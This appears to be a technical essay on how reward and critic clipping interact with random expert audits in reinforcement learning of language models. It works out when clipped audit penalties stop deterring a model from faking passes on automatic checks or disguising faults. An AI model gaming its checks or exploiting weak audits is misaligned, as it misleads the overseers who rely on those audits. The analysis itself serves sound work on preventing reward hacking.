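*Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual account of clipped weights, in which a cap reduces variance but underestimates the reward. Its error bound grows in proportion to the cap, which seems to favour a small one, but the proof assumes policies whose weights never exceed the cap, so the clip never acts. The proof therefore doesn't cover a pipeline with p = 0.01 and a clip bound of 10, where every audit reward for a score of 1 exceeds the clip bound.

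### Outliers that are the whole signal

The trade that Hong and colleagues describe works when there are many weights of many sizes and the cap touches only the largest. *Beyond IPS* (2026), on evaluating advertising systems from logs, shows how little harm clipping can do in that case. In its simulations, the error in the estimated value differed by at most 0.52 percentage points between caps of 10, 20 and 100. Where the logs overlapped only moderately with the system under evaluation, all three caps beat an unweighted model by 4.1 to 8.2 points. Presumably few weights exceeded 10, so clipping them made little difference. A cap of 1, however, removes all the up-weighting.

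Percentile clipping, which statisticians often use to trim outliers, fits audits badly when there is a single audit rate. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* notes that large weights are appropriate in theory for people with a small chance of selection, but that a common practice is to set the largest 1% of weights equal to the 99th percentile. Suppose a pipeline audits 0.5% of a batch and applies this rule to the rewards of all outputs. At least 99.5% of the rewards are 0, so the 99th percentile is 0, and the rule sets every positive audit reward to 0. If the pipeline applies the rule only to the weights of audited outputs, the rule leaves them unchanged, because a single audit rate gives them all the same weight.

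An outlier is worth removing if it's probably a mistake, or if it contributes much more noise than signal. In robotics, for example, designers often add a penalty that grows with the square of a robot's velocity, so a fast swing can produce a huge negative reward. Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, trained simulated machines on seven control tasks and found that all of them learned to reach the target and stay there without a velocity penalty. Sufficiently large penalties generally made them perform worse. Zhang and colleagues think this helps explain why reward clipping works in practice. The clip was reducing a term that the task didn't need, whereas audits are the only reward in a plain audited batch.

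The outlier argument does carry over under some conditions, such as when expert scores vary widely. Suppose 9,999 outputs in 10,000 would score 1, one would score 1,000, and p is 0.1. The scaled rewards are then 10 and 10,000, and the rare output supplies about 9% of the average reward and about 99% of the variance. A clip at 100 doesn't change the rewards from ordinary audits, lowers the average by 9% and reduces the standard deviation from 31.8 to 3.0. That's a good tradeoff unless the output scoring 1,000 is the reason for having experts, and a terrible one if the 1,000 stands for a serious security hole that only an expert would notice.

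The recorded audit probabilities can also be wrong, which changes the effect of a clip. In medical studies, the probabilities come from a fitted model of who receives a treatment, and *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting* (Lee, Lessler and Stuart, 2011) starts from the fact that weighted results are sensitive to errors in that model and to outlying weights. Audit probabilities are more reliable because the training code chooses them, but they can still be wrong if people or the scheduler do something the code doesn't record. If the log gives an output's audit probability as 0.001 and the true figure is 0.01, the code multiplies its score by 1,000 instead of 100, and a clip at 100 happens to correct the error for a score of 1. Clipping doesn't correct errors in the other direction. If experts skip half of the long answers without recording it, the true audit rate for those answers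 is half the recorded rate, so their weights are already too small and clipping makes them smaller still.

Scoring errors are harder to handle. Moya and colleagues use audit weights to estimate how training changes the rate of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and they note that their proof of unbiasedness doesn't cover systematic labeling errors. At p = 0.01, a single wrong verdict enters training multiplied by 100. Clipping the scaled reward limits the damage, but it applies the same limit to correct verdicts, so it helps only if the largest rewards are more likely to be wrong than the others. For typing mistakes, it is better to clip the score before dividing by p. On a scale from 0 to 1, clipping at 1 corrects a score of 10 that should have been 1 and leaves every valid score unchanged.

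### A cap with no clip in the code

Removing the reward clip doesn't guarantee that the audit signal keeps its full size, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which limits how negative any advantage can be. Li and colleagues calculated the effect on a scaled audit for a Countdown-Code group with four cheats and four failures. They add up the cheats' advantages and divide by the group size, so a positive number means that training pushes the model toward cheating. The result is +0.468 with no audit and −0.468 when every passing output is audited. Random audits at p = 0.28 with inverse-probability weighting give an average of +0.016, so they produce a little under half of the change that a full audit would. As p goes to 0, the average returns to +0.468.

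If the audits catch one of the four cheats, its reward is −5.94, the other three cheats keep 1.2, and the failures keep 0.2. After normalisation the caught cheat has an advantage of −2.42, but the −5.94 also lowers the group mean, so each of the three uncaught cheats has an advantage of +0.59. A lower audit rate makes the penalty bigger, but the caught cheat's advantage can't go below −2.47 in a group of eight, so normalisation removes the extra penalty. Li and colleagues show that the order of the steps causes the error. Normalising first, and then dividing an audited group's change in advantages by the probability of auditing that group, gives the right average.

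### One per cent clipped

A team checking whether its clip does harm will probably look at the fraction of values clipped, which many training logs report. At p = 0.01, r = 1 and C = 10, that fraction is only 1%, even though the clip removes 90% of every scaled audit reward.

The fraction of rewards clipped can't exceed the audit rate, because unaudited rewards are 0 and are never clipped. As the audit rate falls, the logged clip fraction therefore looks healthier while less of the audit signal survives. If the scores and the clip bound are all 1, the fraction clipped and the share of the signal that survives both equal the audit rate p. At p = 0.001, 0.1% of rewards are clipped and 0.1% of the audit signal is left.

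Averaging over tokens makes the clipped fraction of rewards look even smaller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes sample PPO code for language models that logs a clipped fraction as the mean over all tokens. That fraction measures clipping of probability changes, where a token average makes sense. But rewards normally arrive only at the last token, so if somebody copies the pattern for rewards and outputs are 500 tokens long, a clipped fraction of 1% of outputs becomes 0.002% of tokens.

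The fix is to divide the number of clipped rewards by the number of audited outputs instead of all outputs, which in this example raises the clipped fraction from 1% to 100%. Plotting the nonzero rewards after the clip also exposes the problem. If the expert gave a range of scores but the plot has a single spike at 10, the clip has set them all to 10.

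## When does clipping change what the policy learns to prefer?

Clipping leaves the aim of training unchanged if every possible output loses the same fraction of its scaled audit reward, even if that fraction is 90%. If outputs lose different fractions, a clip that removes far less can make a harmful behaviour more rewarding than a decent one. Moya and colleagues call a stand-in reward *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, the one with the higher average stand-in reward has the lower average true reward. Here the expert's score is the true reward and the clipped reward is the stand-in.

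### Losses that a larger step size can undo

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by multiplying every reward by the same positive number, potential shaping, S′-redistribution, or a combination of these. Potential shaping adds the change in some measure of progress to each step's reward, so the additions cancel over an episode except for a term fixed by the starting point. S′-redistribution, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it, moves reward between the random outcomes of an action, with a proportional decrease for every increase.

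Dividing audited rewards by the audit probability p is an S′-redistribution if the audit counts as the random outcome, because the zero reward for unaudited outputs offsets the extra reward for audited ones. Clipping lowers the audited reward without raising any other reward to compensate. It preserves the ranking of policies only if it shrinks the average reward of every output by the same factor, up to an added constant for each prompt.

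Clipping shrinks all average rewards by the same factor, leaving the policy's preferences unchanged, when audits are the only source of reward or penalty, all nonzero scores have the same size, and every output has the same audit rate. With scores of −1, 0 and 1, an audit rate of p = 0.01 and a clipping limit of C = 10, the average rewards become −0.1, 0 and 0.1. In plain gradient ascent, a learning rate ten times higher restores the average policy step exactly. GRPO doesn't need this adjustment because it divides by the group's standard deviation, so a reward of 10 or 100 among seven zeros gives the same normalised advantages.

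Retuning the learning rate was enough on Hessel and colleagues' nine-state chain, but they warn that it is not enough for larger problems. However, they were concerned with rewards whose scale varies between games and during training. A constant factor that a team can calculate in advance is much easier to handle.

One experiment found that the clipping range hardly mattered. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems, using a reward learned from expert solutions. The model solved 57% of held-out problems with rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, and 58% with no clipping. Ranges in between gave 52% to 58%, with no steady trend. Because the rewards came at every reasoning step and were not divided by an audit rate, this is decent evidence that clipping ordinary rewards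 can be harmless, but almost no evidence about clipping rewards of 100.

### A drift penalty that keeps its full size

Most pipelines subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, the code usually applies this penalty to each token, separately from the final score, so clipping the score doesn't change the penalty.

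The policy that maximises average reward minus this penalty has a known form. Its probability for an output y is proportional to:

(starting probability of y) × exp(r(y)/β)

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for rewards from human preferences and from automatic checks, and notes that PPO and GRPO only approximate the objective it comes from. At p = 0.01 and C = 10, clipping shrinks scores of size 1 to a tenth on average, so the exponent in the formula becomes r/(10β). This has the same effect as keeping the full audit reward and making the KL penalty ten times stronger.

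Suppose the starting model gives a good answer (score 1) 10% of the time and a bad one (score 0) otherwise, and β is 0.2. Without a clip, the odds of a good answer rise by a factor of e⁵ (about 148), and the best policy gives good answers 94% of the time. With the clip, the odds rise by a factor of only e^0.5 (about 1.65), and the best policy gives good answers 15.5% of the time. The good answer still has the higher reward, but the difference is now too small, relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to make the policy prefer it.

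How much this matters depends on β. At 0.005, the value Wang and colleagues used, a score gap of 1 is so large compared with the penalty that the best policy gives the good answer almost always, with or without the clip. But a run of a few hundred steps can stop well short of that policy, so the balance between score and penalty still matters during training. A stronger penalty isn't always worse. In runs without audits, Wang and colleagues found that the score from their stronger reward models fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak by the end of training at β = 0.001, but at most 0.007 at β = 0.01.

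Training code often adjusts β to hold the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes. If the clip shrinks every reward by the same factor, such code compensates by lowering β until the policy has drifted as far as before. If that factor is ten, a team can also divide β by ten itself, or reset the reference, which means periodically replacing the starting model in the penalty with the current one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of resetting have the same ideal solution as dividing β by k, so ten rounds would cancel the tenfold shrinkage. In its experiments the two methods matched on the learned reward, but resets reached a significantly higher true reward, which the formula can't explain.

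### When severity disappears

A drift penalty changes how far the policy moves. Scores of different sizes can change which behaviour it moves toward.

Suppose an expert scores behaviour X at 0.3 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. Behaviour Y looks better most of the time, scoring 0.5 in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% it does serious damage and scores −10. The true averages are 0.24 for X and −0.025 for Y. At p = 0.01, the scaled scores are 30 for X and 50 or −1,000 for Y. A clip at 10 turns them into 10 for X and 10 or −10 for Y, and the averages become:

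X: 0.8 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.08

Y: (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09

Training now favours Y, because the average clipped reward depends only on how often a behaviour scores above zero minus how often it scores below. Van Hasselt and colleagues made the same objection to clipping on Atari.

A somewhat looser bound makes this worse.

| Clipping bound | Average reward for X | Average reward for Y |
|---|---|---|
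| 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.425 |
| 470 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | −0.025 |

Raising the bound from 10 to 50 restores the full value of the frequent good scores but little of the rare bad score, so Y's advantage grows from 0.01 to 0.21. The correct order returns only when the bound exceeds 470. A team that raises the bound a little and sees rewards rise could easily conclude that the change helped.

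An unclipped reward puts the outputs in the right order on average, but the policy learns that order slowly because an audit finds Y's damage once in 2,000 outputs and the reward for a single Y output has a standard deviation of about 23.

Clipping can also reward a policy for causing damage and then repairing it. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model for progress through a chain of task conditions that depend on one another. Without a clip this is potential shaping, so breaking a condition and restoring it gives zero total reward. With a clip at 0.3, the code cuts a large loss to −0.3 but leaves the recovery unclipped because it comes in several smaller steps. For example, a loss of 0.6 followed by two gains of 0.3 adds up to 0 before the clip and 0.3 after it. In the paper's three-condition example, breaking and repairing the first condition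 gives a total reward of 0.3.

The paper reports no cases of models farming this reward. Negative credit was rare, occurring in 0.4% of turns in one environment and 3.3% to 5% in another. However, in a test of different bounds on a simulated shopping task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model performed best without a clip.

### Faults that auditors rarely check

Clipping can also reverse a preference when audit rates are unequal, even if the scores are modest. Suppose a clumsy fault deserves −0.5 and looks suspicious enough that the code audits it half the time, while a well-disguised fault deserves −1 and is audited 1% of the time. Without a clip, both averages are correct. With C = 10, the clumsy fault keeps its average of −0.5, because its audited reward is only −1, but the disguised fault's audited reward goes from −100 to −10 and its average becomes −0.1. The worse fault is now penalized a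 fifth as much, so training moves the model toward hiding its mistakes. Wang and colleagues have weak evidence that models exploit such gaps, based on a slight excess of outputs just below the threshold of a targeted audit.

### How large must a penalty be to deter?

With a cheap reward, an unaudited fault earns something, and the audits have to take back more than it earned. Take an output that passes the automatic check, so w = 1, but that the expert would score −1. An audit gives it 1 + (−1 − 1)/0.01 = −199, and the average is −1, as it should be. If the code clips the total at 10, the audited reward becomes −10 and the average becomes:

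0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89

On problems the model can solve, a correct answer still earns 1, slightly more than the 0.89 for faking a pass. On problems it can't solve yet, faking a pass earns 0.89, while an honest attempt that fails the check earns 0, as it deserves.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a plain group-mean baseline, an audit scheme affects the average gradient only through the probability of an audit times the correction. Here that product is 0.01 × (−200) = −2 without clipping and 0.01 × (−11) = −0.11 with it.

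While the clip binds, the fault's average reward is (1 − p)w − pC. To push it below the 0 that an honest failure receives, the bound must satisfy:

C > (1 − p)w/p

For w = 1, the limit is 9 at p = 0.1, 99 at p = 0.01 and 999 at p = 0.001. A bound of 10, common in PPO code, only just deters cheating at an audit rate of 10% and fails to at any rate below about 9%. If honest failures receive a reward b instead of 0, the limit becomes ((1 − p)w − b)/p. In Countdown-Code, the reward was 1.2 for a pass and 0.2 for a well-formed failure, and p was 0.28, so the limit is about 2.4. Clipping at 2 would have given cheating a higher expected reward than honest failure, but clipping at 3 would not.

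Wang and colleagues base their audits on Becker's theory of crime and on Allingham and Sandmo's model of tax evasion. In Becker's model, a large fine can make up for a low chance of detection. Clipping caps the fine, so below some audit rate the fine is too small to do this.

At exactly C = 99, the fault and the honest failure have the same average reward, so training favors neither. Li and colleagues analyze a group that contains only cheats and failures, all audited. If caught cheats receive the failure reward, every advantage is zero. If they receive a reward between the failure reward and the pass reward, training still reinforces them. Only a reward below the failure reward pushes the model away from cheating. In the example, the fault needs an average reward of −1 to be discouraged as strongly as the cheap reward encourages it. That requires a bound of 199, at which the clip never acts.

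Moya and colleagues reach a similar condition in a different way. They add a correction to the gradient and prove that the probability of accepted errors falls only if the correction is stronger than the push toward errors from the verifier's reward. Under further assumptions, including that audits cover every kind of accepted error, they also prove an upper bound on the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The part of this bound that remains after long training is inversely proportional to the strength of the correction, so weakening the correction tenfold makes that part ten times larger, though the actual share of errors may rise by less. Their analysis also suggests that a weak correction is riskier if it comes late, because the push toward errors tends to grow as errors make up more of the accepted answers.

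This assumes that no later step limits the penalty. When GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, there may be no clipping bound high enough to make a cheat's average advantage negative. Li and colleagues describe a group of two, with one cheat and one honest failure. The cheat's normalised advantage is +0.71 if no audit catches it and −0.71 if one does, however large the penalty, so its average is negative only if the audit rate is above one half. The same threshold applies to larger groups with one cheat and otherwise identical failures.

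### Where to put the clip

The code can clip the expert's score before dividing it by p, clip the correction (r − w)/p on its own, or clip the sum of the correction and the cheap reward. The table compares these options at p = 0.01 for behaviours X and Y, which have no cheap reward, and for the fault with w = 1 and r = −1. The last column gives the standard deviation of the reward for a single faulty output.

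| Clip | X | Y | Fault | Noise for the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | −0.025 | −1 | 19.9 |
| Expert score at 1 | 0.24 | 0.425 | −1 | 19.9 |
| Correction at 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Sum at 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| Sum at 150 | 0.24 | 0.40 | −0.51 | 15.0 |

Clipping the expert's score before dividing by p avoids most of the reversals. The division then restores the full size of the clipped score on average, so the drift penalty keeps its intended strength, rarely audited faults get the penalty they should, and the fault with w = 1 averages −1. But a bound smaller than the scores that matter hides differences in severity. With scores clipped at 1, Y's damage counts as −1 instead of −10, and Y still ranks above X. The bound has to be above 4.7 to put X first. A team that clips here should choose the bound from the expert's scale, and a scale that stops at −1 has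 the same problem even without clipping.

Clipping scores at 1 reduces the noise for Y from 23 to about 5, but the noise for the fault stays at 19.9 because its score was already within the bound. Averaged over 1,600 faulty outputs, about 16 of them audited, the fault's reward is −1 with a standard error of 0.5, just enough to distinguish it from an honest failure's 0. Clipping the sum at 10 instead gives a much more precise but wrong estimate of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.03.

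Clipping the correction separately hardly differs from clipping the sum if the bounds are equal. The smallest deterring bound is 100 instead of 99, because the audited output keeps its cheap reward of 1. No bound on the sum both deters the fault and removes most of the noise. At C = 99 the standard deviation is 9.95, half the unclipped figure, and any bound that makes the fault earn less on average than an honest failure leaves more noise.

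Clipping the learned reward and the audit correction separately is useful because each can have its own bound. The learned reward may have extreme values that are mostly mistakes, while the audit correction is large by design. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* capped only the squared-velocity penalty in its reward, at 4, and varied the penalty's weight on two simulated machines with five runs per setting. With the cap, small weights worked as well as before, and large weights, which had ruined training without it, recovered much of their performance. The task didn't need the capped penalty, so the result supports capping the learned reward but is little evidence about capping audits.

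Clipping the reward model's score also shifts the average reward if the code computes the audit correction from the unclipped score. Suppose the reward model gives an output 8, the expert would give it −1, the code clips the reward model's scores at 2, and experts audit 1% of outputs. If the code computes the correction from the clipped score, an audited output receives 2 + (−1 − 2)/0.01 = −298, and the average is −1, which matches the expert's score. If it uses the original 8, an audited output receives 2 + (−1 − 8)/0.01 = −898, and the average is −7.

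Clipping the reward model's score before the audit correction never biases the average, whatever the bound, because the audits correct for the clipping as well as for the reward model's own errors. When the extreme score is a mistake, clipping also reduces the noise, here from a standard deviation of about 90 to about 30. If the expert agrees with the 8, however, the audits have to make up the 6 that clipping removed, and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 60.

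## What happens when the critic's targets or updates are clipped?

Clipping the reward changes both the policy's advantages and the critic's targets. PPO code can also clip numbers that only the critic uses, in which case the policy still receives the full scaled audit reward. Whether this clipping does harm depends on how heavily the advantages rely on the critic.

If the expert score is 1 and the audit rate is 0.01, the value target is 100 when an audit happens and 0 otherwise, and a critic that minimises squared error settles at the correct value, 1. Four kinds of clipping are easy to confuse here. The code can cap the target, restrict the values the critic can predict, cap the error between prediction and target, or limit how far a prediction moves in one round.

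### Capped targets and fixed ranges

Suppose one output in a hundred gets a reward of 100 and the rest get 0, so the average reward is 1. If the code caps the critic's targets at 10, the critic's estimate settles at 0.1. Clipping the reward at 10 would lower its average by the same share, but here the reward is not clipped. Outputs therefore seem to beat the baseline by 0.9 on average, when the average difference should be 0.

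Some critics give a probability to each of a fixed list of values, called bins, and predict the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities. When a target falls between two bins, the code splits the probability between them so that their weighted average equals the target. When a target lies beyond the last bin, the code puts all the probability on the last bin. If the bins run from −10 to 10 and the targets reach 100, the critic learns a probability of 0.01 for the bin at 10 and 0.99 for the bin at 0, so it again predicts 0.1 instead of the correct value of 1. The bins have to cover the targets, which is easy to overlook because the correct value lies well inside the range.

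Widening the range has little downside. If 51 bins run from −100 to 100, they are 4 apart, and the critic can still predict 1 by giving a probability of 0.01 to the bin at 100 and the rest to the bin at 0. Such critics usually train on cross-entropy loss, which keeps the error signal for each bin at or below 1 in size, however distant the target. With a wide enough range, the critic can get the average right without the huge gradients that a target of 100 causes under squared error. This follows from the loss function alone, and the critic would still need many outputs to learn a probability as small as 1%.

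Squashing the targets doesn't work as well. Suppose the code trains the critic with squared error on log(1 + target), then reverses the transformation to get a prediction. The critic's output settles at 0.046, the average of 4.6 and 0 in their usual proportions, which gives a prediction of 0.047.

### Capped errors

The 2015 version of DQN capped the difference between prediction and target at 1, which has the same effect on training as the *Huber loss* with a threshold of 1. This loss is quadratic for errors up to a threshold, d, and linear beyond it, so the pull on a prediction is proportional to its error up to d and stays constant at d for larger errors.

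Suppose the prediction is v, somewhere between 0 and d. An audited output has an error of almost 100, which the loss cuts to d. An unaudited output has an error of only v, which the loss leaves alone. The prediction stops moving when the average pulls balance:

Upward pull: p × d

Downward pull: (1 − p) × v

Resting point: v = pd/(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 and d = 1, the critic settles at 0.0101, about 1% of the correct value of 1. The expert score doesn't appear in the formula. A score of 0.2 gives an audited target of 20, but the loss also cuts that error to 1, so the critic again settles at 0.0101. DQN, which chooses actions by their predicted values, would rank an action worth 0.2 and one worth 1 equally.

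Lowering the threshold d moves the critic's prediction from the mean of its targets toward their median, which is 0 because 99 out of 100 targets are 0. The cap stops mattering only when d reaches 99, the size of the error on an audited output when the prediction is correct.

The error cap does more harm in one respect when the automatic check also supplies a reward. The earlier fault that passes this check has a target of 1 without an audit and −199 with one, and its correct value is −1. With d = 1, the critic settles at 0.99, so it has learned the automatic check's reward and almost nothing from the audits.

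Even without audits, the Huber loss did worse than squared error on all five simulated robot tasks in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), at every Huber threshold tested. The study trained more than 250,000 agents to compare implementation choices.

### PPO's limit on movement

The original PPO paper trained its critic with plain squared error. The standard code does something else, which Engstrom and colleagues write as the larger of two terms:

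loss = max[(V − T)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − T)²]

V is the critic's current prediction, V_old is its prediction at the start of the round, T is the value target, and ε is the allowed distance. Value clipping is meant to stop the value of a state from changing too quickly, according to *value clip*, a documentation page from the open-source reinforcement learning project OpenDILab.

The gradient vanishes when the prediction has moved more than ε from its old value and is closer to the target than the edge of the allowed range is. For example, if V_old is 0, ε is 0.2 and T is 100, the gradient vanishes when the prediction rises just past 0.2.

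- At V = 0, both terms are 10,000, and the gradient has its full size of 200.
- At V = 0.25, the first term is 9,950 and the second is 9,960. The second is larger and doesn't change with V, so the gradient is zero.
- At V = −0.5, the prediction has moved the wrong way. The first term is 10,100 and the second is 10,040, so the gradient pushes V back toward the target.

The target is 100 throughout. Unlike the other three operations, this one doesn't directly limit the final value, and a critic can in principle reach any value over enough rounds. Whether it reaches the right value depends on how training on one output changes the critic's estimates for others.

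First consider a critic with a separate entry for every state, so that an audit of one output affects only that output's entry. Suppose each round takes ten steps, and each step closes 1% of the gap to the target. The clipping limit of 0.2 has no effect until the prediction has moved, so the first step after an audit raises the entry by about 1. The entry is then far past the limit, and the other nine steps have zero gradient. Without an audit, the target is 0, the entry moves by much less than 0.2, and all ten steps take effect. Audited rounds therefore get a tenth as many effective steps as unaudited ones, and the entry settles at an average of about 0.11 instead of 1.

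Taking many more, smaller steps makes the result worse. An audit then raises the entry by 0.2, and the next unaudited round reverses the whole increase, so the long-run average is 0.002. The limit is harmless only if a whole round moves the entry by less than 0.2. With ten steps a round, each step could close at most 0.02% of the gap, and at that rate the critic would need about 350 rounds to get halfway to the correct value.

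At the opposite extreme, a critic makes one shared prediction for all outputs and trains on the average loss over a batch of 2,000. About 20 of the outputs have a target of 100 and the rest have 0, so training moves the prediction toward their mean of about 1. When the prediction passes 0.2, the audited outputs stop contributing a gradient and the unaudited ones pull it back, so it stops at the limit. The next round starts from 0.2 and ends at 0.4. The critic reaches 1 after about five rounds and stays close to it, because batches with too many audits are about as common as batches with too few.

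Small batches break this symmetry. A batch of 32 contains no audit 72% of the time, and the prediction then falls by up to 0.2. The other 28% of batches have an average target of at least 3.1 but raise the prediction by only 0.2. If the critic trains to convergence on each batch, its prediction averages about 0.12. The balance shifts toward increases at around 70 outputs per batch, where a batch is as likely as not to contain an audit.

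A real critic lies between these extremes because it generalises from one text to similar ones. The effect of PPO's value clipping therefore depends on how many audits fall among outputs that the critic treats as alike, which may be only a few even in a large batch.

### How critic errors reach the policy

If the code computes advantages from full returns, even a badly wrong critic doesn't bias the policy. The critic predicts from the text before each token, so its prediction is a valid baseline.

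Clipping the critic's targets or updates adds almost no noise when the audit rate p is 0.01, because nearly all the noise comes from which outputs get audited. For an output with score 1 and a baseline b, the average squared advantage is 99 + (1 − b)². This is 99 for a perfect critic, 99.8 for one that predicts 0.1, and 100 for one that predicts 0.

Most PPO code can also use *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), which mixes the final reward with the critic's later predictions in proportions set by λ, a number between 0 and 1. As Shen and colleagues explain, λ = 1 gives the full return minus the critic's prediction, and lower values reduce noise but let the critic's errors into the advantages.

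If the only reward arrives at the end and the code doesn't discount later rewards, the reward has a direct weight of λ^L in the advantage of a token L steps before the last. For λ = 0.95, this weight is 0.6 at 10 steps, 0.08 at 50 and 0.006 at 100, so an audited reward of 100 directly adds about 0.6 to the advantage of a token 100 steps earlier. The other 99.4% of the weight is on the critic's predictions for the text after that token, with half of the total on the next 14 predictions.

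Setting λ below 1 is attractive when audits are rare. With full returns, the random choice of audits gives every token's advantage a standard deviation of about 10. With λ = 0.95, its direct contribution to the advantage of a token 100 steps from the end has a standard deviation of only 0.06. But the expert's judgment then reaches early tokens almost entirely through the critic.

Suppose an early token decides whether the output will score 1 or 0, and the critic can tell which as soon as that token appears. The average advantage of the good choice should then be 1 higher than that of the bad one. The table shows how much of this difference remains for a token 100 steps before the end, with λ = 0.95 and an unclipped reward, for both kinds of value target (the final reward and the GAE mixture).

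| Critic's training | Prediction before the last token | Prediction 100 tokens earlier | Share of difference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Final reward as target, capped at 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11% |
| GAE mixture as target, capped at 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 32% |
| Final reward as target, error capped at 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.6% |
| GAE mixture as target, error capped at 1 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 5.5% |

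The mixture does better because an early token's target contains only a small part of the audited reward, too small for the cap to cut. A cap of 10 affects the last 46 tokens. Each token's target also uses the critic's predictions for later tokens, so the critic's values are higher for tokens further from the end, but they stay well below 1.

With λ = 1, every row would be 100%. The damage is also smaller near the end of the output, where the reward reaches the tokens directly. With the error capped at 1 and the final reward as target, a token 10 steps from the end keeps 60% of the difference.

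This uneven loss could teach a model to start cheating and then avoid only the last few tokens of it. An error-capped critic predicts 0.99 for the fault that passes the automatic check. If the model commits to that fault 100 tokens before the end and the critic recognises it immediately, the last token receives an average reward of −1, as it should. But the token where the model commits to the fault receives about 0.98 before subtracting its baseline, compared with 0 for a token that leads to an honest failure. Training would push the model toward the decision to cheat and away from the tokens that complete it. No experiment has shown this, but it follows from the arithmetic if the critic is good at recognising the fault.

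Critic errors can also reach the policy through shared parameters. If the policy and critic share layers, a critic error of 100 sends a very large gradient into the layers that produce the policy's text. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that separate networks appeared to do better on four of their five tasks. Separating the networks keeps critic errors out of the policy's layers, but the errors can still affect the policy through the advantages.

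### Did value clipping help in experiments?

PPO's value clipping was one of the four tricks that Engstrom and colleagues tested in full. They trained agents on two simulated walking tasks, using all 16 combinations of the tricks, five random seeds per combination and the best learning rate from a grid. Reward normalisation, a falling learning rate and the initial network weights each had a significant effect. Engstrom and colleagues don't list value clipping among the tricks that mattered, which is mild evidence that it made little difference.

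Andrychowicz and colleagues found clearer evidence against value clipping. It hurt performance at every threshold they tried, and they recommend leaving it out. They chose each agent's settings at random, so that value clipping appeared alongside many combinations of other choices, then grouped the agents by value-clipping setting and compared the scores near the top of each group.

They also found that normalising the critic's targets was crucial on two tasks, helped slightly on two others and significantly hurt on the fifth. They had turned value clipping off for this test in case the two interacted. They probably do, because the clipping range ε is a distance in the critic's units. If the code divides every target by 10, the same ε allows ten times as much movement in the original units.

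*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence for clipping. In PPO agents trained on eight simulated control tasks, extreme values became more common in both the policy and critic gradients as training went on. At the first step of a round, the critic's gradient is the advantage multiplied by the gradient of its prediction. Dividing by the advantage removed the extremes, so the advantages were causing them. Reusing the same data for further steps made the extremes worse, but PPO's clipping of the policy objective, the critic's loss and the gradient substantially counteracted this effect.

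Garg and colleagues then replaced all three clips with a method from robust statistics. It splits the data into blocks, averages the gradients in each block and takes a kind of median of the averages. This nearly matched the performance of standard PPO. They conclude that PPO's clips help mainly by limiting the effect of extreme gradients, which suggests a reason to clip when those extremes are noise.

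Audit rewards are extreme by design, so the robust method would be risky for them. If 2,048 outputs were split into 64 blocks of 32, about 72% of the blocks would contain no audit at p = 0.01. The median would reflect those blocks, and the expert's scores would barely affect the update. Eight blocks of 256 would be much safer, because only about 8% of them would contain no audit.

All three of these studies used control tasks with rewards throughout an episode. There is less evidence from language models. In the experiments behind PPO-max, a 2023 recipe for language models, changes to the advantages and to the critic's loss interfered with each other. Training converged either with reward scaling and value clipping, or with normalising and clipping applied only to the rewards and advantages. The PPO-max paper advises against mixing the two approaches, although PPO-max itself uses both a reward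 clip and a value clip. The experiments used λ = 0.9, which gives a final reward a direct weight of only 0.00003 on a token 100 steps earlier, so the policies relied even more on the critic.

The developers' tests had no audits, so they provide little evidence about a critic whose target is 100 for one output in a hundred. They did find that training the critic on its own before PPO began made the run more stable, which they attributed to better advantage estimates. With audits, this would also give the critic time to average over many outputs before the policy started to depend on it.

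### Library defaults

Current libraries differ in both value clipping and λ, and λ probably matters more. *训练配置参数与指标说明*, the 2026 settings guide for verl, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, lists defaults of ε = 0.5 and λ = 1. With λ = 1, the critic's errors don't bias the policy. Hugging Face's *ppo config*, a copy of the PPO settings from the TRL training library, lists ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.95, and with that λ the critic's errors can reach early tokens. A team that starts using audits with the TRL settings should check λ before the clip.

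TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, turns value clipping off by default. According to its documentation, the clip has no effect if the old value comes from the current version of the critic, since V and V_old are then equal. For the same reason, the clip has no effect on the first step in any round.

verl's defaults also make only one pass over each batch, so value clipping has few chances to act. A batch of 1,024 prompts goes through in minibatches of 256, which gives the critic four steps if each prompt has one output. On the first step the clip does nothing. On the others it can act only if earlier steps have already moved the critic's predictions by more than 0.5.

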